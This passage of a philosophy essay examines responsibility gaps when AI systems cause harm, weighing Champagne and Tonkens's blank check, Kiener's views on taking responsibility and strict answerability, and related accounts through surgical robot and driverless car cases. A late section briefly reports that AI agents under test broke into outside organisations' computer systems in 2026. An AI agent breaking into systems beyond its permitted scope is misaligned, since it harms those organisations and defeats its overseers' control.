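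Vouching can still have serious consequences. One of Champagne and Tonkens's examples is a parent who vouches for a grown child's mortgage. If the child stops paying, the parent owes the bank the money, although the default isn't the parent's fault. The parent deserves blame only for refusing to pay. Similarly, a commander who vouches for a drone could owe the victims compensation, an explanation and an apology. Champagne and Tonkens would find this too little, at least if it stopped at compensation, which they think bypasses justice. But this is what their example supports, and it is close to Kiener's view that people can take on answerability in advance.

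They also argue that the blank check deters reckless use. Someone who might go to prison for a robot's behaviour has a strong incentive to train it for longer, or not to release it at all. This is probably true, and it gives the blank check an advantage over an apology after the fact. Ordinary penalties for negligence also give people a reason to be careful, but negligence can be hard to prove when a machine is opaque, and a person who has vouched for the machine can't use that difficulty to avoid responsibility.

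Deterrence is a reason to threaten someone with a penalty, but it doesn't make her blameworthy if she did nothing wrong. The threat could also make people too cautious to use machines that would have saved lives. Champagne and Tonkens reply that less autonomous robots might provide most or all of the same benefits. That may be true for some uses, but when a robot is safer than a person because it is autonomous, giving up that autonomy leads to more deaths.

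### Is taking responsibility afterwards a kind of martyrdom?

Champagne and Tonkens classify the ways of making someone responsible by asking whether the person volunteers and whether this happens before or after the harm. This gives four options:

| | Before the harm | After the harm |
|---|---|---|
| The person volunteers | Blank check | Martyr |
| Others impose it | Framing | Scapegoat |

A fifth option, pretense, is to treat the robot as if it cared about blame. They compare this with the people of Falaise, who in 1386 dressed a pig in a man's clothes and hanged it for harming infants. They rank pretense lowest, because it lets the humans escape blame. Framing and scapegoating rank next lowest, since both blame someone who never agreed to it. They class Kiener's retrospective option as martyrdom, which they rank second, below the blank check.

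Their first objection to martyrs is that nothing determines who should step forward. They discuss Enoch's example of a parent who takes responsibility for a teenage son's crime. The parent is the obvious person to do so, but a robot has no parent to fill this role. If a stranger insisted on answering for the boy, people would find it intrusive and wonder about her motives. And if a Hollywood celebrity asked to go to prison for the genocide in Darfur, a decent community would refuse, since punishing her would help her harm herself.

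Champagne and Tonkens are right about the celebrity, but she isn't doing what Kiener proposes. He excludes strangers, and he denies that anyone can volunteer for blame. Hale would offer Ruth an explanation and an apology for an operation that he supervised. They also report that Kiener considers self-initiated responsibility "mistaken", but he used the word only about making oneself liable to blame. They have a good point about selection, though. Vouching identifies one person in advance, while Kiener's proposal leaves Ruth waiting to see whether Hale, Mei or anybody else comes forward.

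They add that a volunteer's apology would go beyond her duty and wouldn't fix anything, because it falls short of blame. Kiener has the stronger argument here, since their objection assumes that only blame could fix the problem. Ruth may care more about learning what happened and having someone acknowledge it. If she wants someone punished, Kiener's proposal can't help her, but the blank check could help her only by punishing a person who may be faultless.

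Another problem is that too few people may volunteer. Champagne and Tonkens handle this better, because under their scheme every active robot has someone who has accepted responsibility for it. Kiener admits that the power he describes can't guarantee this. To reduce the problem, he borrows their idea and suggests that institutions could make answerability a condition of certain roles. The objections to strict liability have less force here, because owing an explanation is a much lighter burden than facing prison.

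They are also right that martyrs don't deter. Without the commander's vouching, the robot would stay off, whereas Ruth would be paralysed even without Hale's declaration. But Kiener doesn't offer retrospective responsibility as a way to prevent harm, and it can offer something to victims whom the blank check can't help. Many systems are already in use without anyone having vouched for them, and a person who did vouch may have died by the time the harm occurs. A hospital could require someone to accept answerability before it switches on a robot and still let other people take responsibility afterwards.

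### Moral entanglement

Kiener and his critics both rely on a declaration to create responsibility. Goetze (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, argues instead that computing professionals already have moral reasons to take responsibility for their systems, even when they are not to blame. He starts from ordinary cases of responsibility for someone else's behaviour. If a child angrily pours hot gravy into a cousin's lap at a family dinner, the parents should apologise, check that the cousin is unhurt and help to clean up. If they only scolded the child, as a bystander might, they would show that they had failed to understand something about being a parent.

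Goetze explains this by moral entanglement, which exists when it is unclear where one's own agency ends and another's behaviour begins. Mei, the engineer who trained the surgical robot's software, is entangled with it. She chose the training data and goals and judged when training was complete, so her intentions partly shape what the robot does even when she can't predict it. Her profession also puts her in a good position to anticipate and correct harm. She should therefore apologise, help Ruth make sense of what happened and try to prevent a repetition. Doctors, officers and policy-makers can be entangled as well.

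Goetze's account explains more fully than Kiener's why Mei should step forward. It also covers good outcomes, for which Goetze thinks developers may take some credit, while Kiener confines his argument to harm and doubts that it extends further. But Goetze makes the strength of the duty depend on how important the connection is to the person's identity, which is an odd measure of what Ruth can demand. Mei doesn't seem to owe Ruth less than a colleague who lives for engineering does, even if Mei works only to pay the rent.

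### Sharing responsibility in healthcare

Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby (2023) make the proposal closest to Kiener's in *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI*. They use the normative power he describes but divide the responsibility among several parties. In their main example, a radiologist suspects that a tumour is malignant, but an AI system with a better record than his classifies it as benign with high confidence. The system is a black box, meaning that even its programmers can't explain how it reached this result. The radiologist defers to it and doesn't recommend a biopsy, and the patient dies of the cancer.

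Lang and colleagues would have the clinicians and the hospital take responsibility for explaining the recommendation and responding to the harm, perhaps including the family's financial losses. The programmers and their company would take responsibility for anticipating errors and preventing their recurrence. Each group has similar tasks with ordinary tools. The groups also knowingly chose to make or use a system whose errors they couldn't predict, so Lang and colleagues think it would be wrong for them to refuse to deal with the consequences.

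This division helps with Kiener's problem that Hale and Mei can each wait for the other to take responsibility. If Hale's task is to talk to Ruth and Mei's is to work on the software, neither can excuse doing nothing by saying the other should act.

Kiener is less convincing about the status of the duty. He borrows the philosopher Shlomo Cohen's idea of "forced supererogation", according to which taking responsibility is especially praiseworthy and refusing is wrong but not blameworthy. People usually escape blame for a wrong because they have an excuse. A radiologist who knows that he should take responsibility, could easily do so and refuses anyway doesn't seem to have one. So either he is blameworthy or it is doubtful that refusing was wrong.

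They also suggest that a clinician might say "it was my fault" to settle the matter, even if he doesn't believe he deserves the blame. On Kiener's view this can't work, because saying so doesn't make him at fault, and it might mislead the family about what happened. The radiologist could take responsibility without claiming fault and explain that he relied on the system because it had been right more often than he had, though he still couldn't tell them why it classified this tumour as benign.

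## Where does the proposal fall short, and how has Kiener revised it?

In 2022 Kiener conceded two limits to his proposal. A declaration can make Hale answerable to Ruth but can't make him blameworthy, so a gap in blame may remain. And since people are usually free not to take responsibility, perhaps nobody will, which would leave Ruth with no one answerable to her. Two years later he gave up a more basic assumption, that nobody is responsible in such cases until someone takes responsibility.

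### What the declaration leaves open

The gap in blame is probably the smaller problem, because if Hale and Mei did nothing wrong, nobody deserves blame for Ruth's injury. Ruth may still want to see someone punished, but Hale has no matching interest in being punished, so Kiener doesn't think Ruth's wish can support a power to make oneself punishable.

The shortage of volunteers is more serious. Kiener's partial remedy is to make answerability a condition of certain roles. A hospital could require every surgeon who uses the robot to accept, before the first operation, that he will answer to patients it injures. This would probably work in most hospitals, but surgeons would take on little of this responsibility at will. Hale chooses once, when he takes the job, and can't later decline to answer for a particular operation. Kiener had criticised Champagne and Tonkens for giving their commander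 only one such choice, though a single choice is easier to accept here because the burden is lighter. If every hospital adopts the rule, Hale must either answer to patients or give up robotic surgery.

It also becomes unclear what the declaration contributes. People expect drivers to answer for accidents because they drive, even though drivers never sign anything accepting this. If a surgeon could become answerable through his work in the same way, he wouldn't need to declare anything. Kiener's later view is close to this.

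### The four gaps

Of the four gaps Santoni de Sio and Mecacci identify, the 2022 proposal doesn't address the culpability gap, because it doesn't deal with blame. An explanation also wouldn't pay Ruth's medical bills. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) still treat who must compensate the victim as a separate question.

In the example of the moral accountability gap, which looks like a better match for the proposal, the doctor already owes her patient an explanation. She can't give it because the diagnostic system is opaque, and a declaration of responsibility would give her an obligation she already has without helping her understand the system. Buddeberg (2026) observes in *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* that when nobody understands how a system reached its conclusion, people can at best explain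 the intentions behind its use. Kiener thinks that this can be enough, because answering for a harm doesn't require a detailed report of what happened. The lorry driver may answer the child's parents adequately by saying that he did his best and could not have prevented the accident, and they are entitled to hear this from him even if they already know that he took care. Hale can give Ruth this kind of answer, but Ruth may never find out why the robot made that cut.

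Public officials also owe explanations that they can't give. A caseworker who takes responsibility for a wrongly refused benefit gives the claimant somebody to talk to, but a contractor has the information the claimant needs. Requiring contractors to accept answerability as a condition of the contract would help more. A declaration of responsibility made after the harm comes too late to close the active responsibility gap. One made beforehand might help, because an engineer who has agreed to answer to future patients has a reason to test more carefully. However, a declaration can't replace training for soldiers, and a manager who thinks privacy is someone else's concern is unlikely to volunteer one.

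Someone who denies the gap, as Tigard does, may wonder what a declaration would achieve. In 2022 Kiener suggested that it could transfer responsibility instead of creating it. If fifty people worked on the robot, it may be unclear whether any of them bears more than a marginal share of responsibility for Ruth's injury, and Hale could step in as the main person responsible. Tigard could probably accept this, since he regards responsibility as a flexible practice. But "transfer" is misleading. Debtors can't normally pass their debts to a friend without asking the creditor, and Ruth shouldn't lose a claim on Mei because Hale has taken responsibility. It is safer to say that Hale becomes the first person for Ruth to turn to, while everyone else keeps whatever responsibility they had.

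### Can a declaration create responsibility out of the blue?

Kiener later wrote that the strongest objection to his view, and to Enoch's, is that nobody can create responsibility out of the blue. If Hale is not responsible on Monday for Ruth's injury, it is hard to see how he could become responsible on Tuesday by saying that he is, since nothing about the operation has changed.

Kiener argues that people can make themselves answerable by taking responsibility, largely on the grounds that it would be good if they could. But it would also be good if doctors could cure people by declaring them healthy. Health is not like obligation, but Kiener's own view of blame shows that usefulness isn't enough in ethics either. A power to make oneself blameworthy might deter recklessness and comfort victims, yet he denies that it exists, because blame has to fit the facts about fault. So he has to explain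 why answerability is different. His best answer is probably that answerability, as he defines it, consists of obligations, which people often take on by speaking, as when they make promises, whereas blame is a response to what someone did. This shows that a power to make oneself answerable is possible, but not that people have it.

Some philosophers doubt that this type of argument could show it. Victor Tadros, in an abstract for the University of Kent's *94th Joint Session of the Mind Association and Aristotelian Society*, rejects the idea that normative powers exist because they are useful. He also rejects accounts based on normative interests, the kind that Owens gives and Kiener borrows. Ruth Chang argues in *Do We Have Normative Powers* that normative considerations can't explain how people create reasons by willing, and proposes a metaphysical explanation instead. According to *Who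 believes in robust normative powers?* (2026), neither side in the wider dispute can simply win.

If Tadros or Chang is right, Owens's account of promising fails too, but nobody would conclude that promises don't bind, because people are surer that they do than of any theory about why. The power to take responsibility that Kiener proposes lacks this independent support, so the case for it depends much more on the theory being right. His contractualist argument moves more directly from the power's usefulness to its existence, but it helps only those who accept contractualism.

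### Strict moral answerability

In his revision, Kiener avoids the objection by arguing that some responsibility existed all along. He developed the idea in "Strict Moral Answerability", published in *Ethics* in 2024. The article starts from what he calls the Lorry Driver Paradox, a set of three claims about the driver that each seem plausible but can't all be true. Kiener then applied his solution to AI in "AI and Responsibility: No Gap, but Abundance", which appeared online in 2024 and in print in 2025.

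On this view, a person is answerable for a harm, even if she was not at fault, if she caused it or contributed to it (the causation clause) and had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind (the obligation clause). The lorry driver killed the child, and anyone who drives has an obligation to guard against hitting people, so he is answerable even though he did everything it required. A passer-by who saw the accident is not answerable, because she didn't contribute to it. Kiener takes the word "strict" from strict liability, but an answerable person can avoid blame by showing that she took due care, whereas a strictly liable defendant can't avoid liability that way.

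Kiener's argument for this view builds on the legal philosopher John Gardner, who held that when someone fails to act on a reason, it remains as a reason to do the next best thing. If a father has a reason to take his children to the beach and an emergency at work prevents it, he now has a reason to take them tomorrow, or at least to apologise. The lorry driver's precautions have failed, and Kiener concludes that answering to the parents is at least part of the next best thing he can do. By answering, he recognises that they have a claim on him, which partly balances an accident in which they bore nearly all the loss. Dismissing the death as bad luck that has nothing to do with him would be disrespectful and would harm them further. Kiener offers this as the best explanation of what the driver owes, and says the argument isn't conclusive.

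Gardner's principle doesn't fit the driver's case neatly. It concerns reasons that someone failed to conform to, but the driver fully conformed to his obligation to guard against collisions. Kiener has to treat the mismatch between what the precautions were for and what happened as another kind of non-conformity. Sliwa's view that people have a duty not to injure one another fits Gardner's principle better, because the driver certainly breached that duty. But it is less useful for AI, because it isn't clear that Hale and Mei injured Ruth, while both plainly had an obligation to guard against injuries like hers.

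Shoemaker objects that a person can answer for something only if she had an opportunity to respond to the reasons against it, and nobody has that opportunity when the harm is unforeseeable. As Baum and colleagues report, Kiener replies that the opportunity can come earlier. The driver couldn't respond to anything when the child ran out, but he had already responded to the reasons against hitting people when he checked his brakes and kept to the speed limit. A critic might say that this makes him answerable for his brakes and his speed, but not for the death. Kiener could answer that the driver took these precautions against exactly this kind of death, so it is natural for the parents to ask him about the death as well as the precautions. This seems to show that strict answerability is coherent, though it may not convince someone who thinks the driver was merely unlucky.

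### Carol's software and Dan's tyres

Many people contribute to the harm that an AI system causes, which makes AI cases more complicated than the lorry driver's. In one of Kiener's examples, Carol designs a driverless car's software to speed up when the sensors detect a clear road. The software occasionally mistakes a brief gap in fog for a clear road. Dan, the owner, fits tyres that save fuel but grip badly in the wet. One foggy day the car speeds up, the tyres don't grip and it crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres would have caused the crash alone.

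Kiener argues that Carol and Dan are each answerable for the whole crash. He disagrees here with Sara Bernstein, who says that people are responsible only for the part of an outcome that they cause. Suppose two assassins fire one bullet each, and the victim dies only because both hit. Neither assassin caused a part of the death, since a death has no parts. Each of them partly caused a whole death. Kiener also follows Michael Zimmerman in denying that responsibility is like a pie, in which each person's slice gets smaller as more people join in. The size of Carol's contribution may affect how strong her obligation to answer is, and whether the victims should go to her first, but not whether she is answerable. (Dan may seem careless, because the poor grip didn't worry him, but a more careful owner would be answerable too.)

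People are answerable for an outcome only if they actually contributed to it. In another version of the case, a glitch in Dan's settings makes the car speed up. Carol's backup system would have malfunctioned with the same result if Dan's settings hadn't, but only Dan is answerable because her system didn't contribute to what happened.

Kiener assumes that everyone involved in developing or using an AI system has a general obligation to guard against its usual risks, and more specific obligations that depend on their role. Engineers should build in fail-safes, testers should try out unusual situations, and users should stay alert. So when an AI system causes harm, many people will normally be answerable for it, which Kiener calls responsibility abundance. On this view, Hale and Mei owe Ruth an answer from the moment she is injured, whatever they say afterwards. In 2022, Kiener held that their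 involvement gave them only the power to take responsibility.

Baum and colleagues apply the same idea to AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. Their example is an academic whose agent handles her correspondence and sends an unpublished manuscript to the wrong person. She is answerable for this even if her instructions were adequate. If the agent failed to follow them, the company that provided it is answerable as well, and each is answerable for the whole harm.

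Kiener may now make too many people answerable. Suppose a hospital clerk moved Ruth's operation a day earlier, and the robot would not have made the same cut on the original date. The clerk contributed to the injury, at least if a cause is anything without which the harm would not have happened. She also has some obligation to protect patients. But it would be odd if she owed Ruth an answer for the cut. Kiener could say that the clerk's obligation covers mistakes like mixed-up records but not surgical errors. This is probably right, but then his view depends heavily on how narrowly he defines each person's obligation, and the general obligation he gives everyone is broad.

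Abundant answerability also leaves the gap in blame open. Kiener replies that a gap exists only where responsibility is needed but absent. Nobody is responsible for the movements of the planets, for example, but this isn't a gap because nobody needs to be. Once people have a feasible and fair practice of holding one another answerable, he doubts that they will need blame too, except where the answers reveal fault. This is plausible when everyone took care, but by Kiener's own account that practice doesn't exist yet.

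### Too many people to ask

The practice is difficult to establish. If dozens of people are answerable for Ruth's injury, holding them all answerable is not feasible, but singling out a few would be arbitrary and unjust.

This would be a severe problem if the people involved faced prison, but asking for an explanation is easier. Forty engineers can't each visit Ruth, but they can write to her together. Singling people out also seems less unjust if responsibility isn't a fixed amount to be divided among them. When Ruth asks only Mei for an answer, she asks for no more than Mei owes her. Mei might resent having to face Ruth while her colleagues stay at home, but this is a fairly mild complaint. And the choice needn't be arbitrary, because Kiener allows that victims may have reason to approach the larger contributors first. *Closing the Responsibility Gap* (2025) offers another way to choose,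 by allocating responsibility according to "prerequisite control" and the personal benefits people expected. Baum and colleagues now call abundance a tractable problem about the order in which victims should seek answers.

The dilemma still gives Kiener a new use for taking responsibility. By declaring that he takes responsibility, Hale permits Ruth to hold him answerable without injustice, because he can't complain that she singled him out. Similarly, if ten dinner guests all ought to help with the washing-up, it is unfair for the host to pick one, unless that guest has offered. Kiener (2025), in *Moral Responsibility and Artificial Intelligence*, keeps a chapter on closing the gap "at will", directly after the one on abundance. The book also draws on the law of state immunity, which offers a close parallel. A state that waives its immunity lets a foreign court hear a claim against it, but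 the waiver doesn't create the claim.

This largely answers the creation objection, but it means giving up Kiener's original argument. He had argued that only a power to take responsibility could serve Ruth's interest in being owed an answer, since nobody owed her one. If Hale and Mei owe her an answer anyway, the power serves only her interest in having someone she can fairly ask. The shortage of volunteers also remains a problem, though a milder one. If nobody comes forward, it may be unfair for Ruth to single anyone out. But she can still ask, and anyone who refuses her fails in a duty, which was not generally the case on the 2022 view.

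The revision doesn't help with people who were involved but didn't contribute. Carol, for example, is not answerable for the crash when her backup system never came into operation. In 2022 Kiener would have let her take responsibility because she helped to develop the car. But since she is not already answerable, her declaration would have to create answerability, and the old objection applies in full.

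### The break-ins of 2026

In 2026, AI agents under test broke into the computer systems of outside organisations. A company that publishes an account of such an incident does not thereby take responsibility for it, because it can explain what happened without accepting that it owes anyone an explanation. Those organisations also have no say in what the account covers. On Kiener's 2022 view, someone who ran the tests could change this by telling the organisations that she takes responsibility. On his later view, she is probably answerable already, because she contributed to the break-ins and had an obligation to guard against them. If someone set up a test carelessly, she is at fault in the ordinary way, and there was no responsibility gap to close.

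It is less clear whether a company can take responsibility or only the people in it can. Kiener's examples are mostly individuals, but *Moral Responsibility, AI, and Complex Collectives* (Kiener 2023) describes responsibility gaps as situations in which nobody is responsible "individually or collectively", which leaves room for companies. Companies already make promises and sign contracts, and states, not individual officials, waive state immunity. A company may also be better able to take precautions against a repetition than an engineer who could leave next year. However, a company can't feel regret, and someone in Ruth's position may want to hear from a person who was there. That matters less when the victim is another company. In either case, if responsibility isn't a fixed amount to be divided up, the company's declaration doesn't excuse its employees from answering as well.
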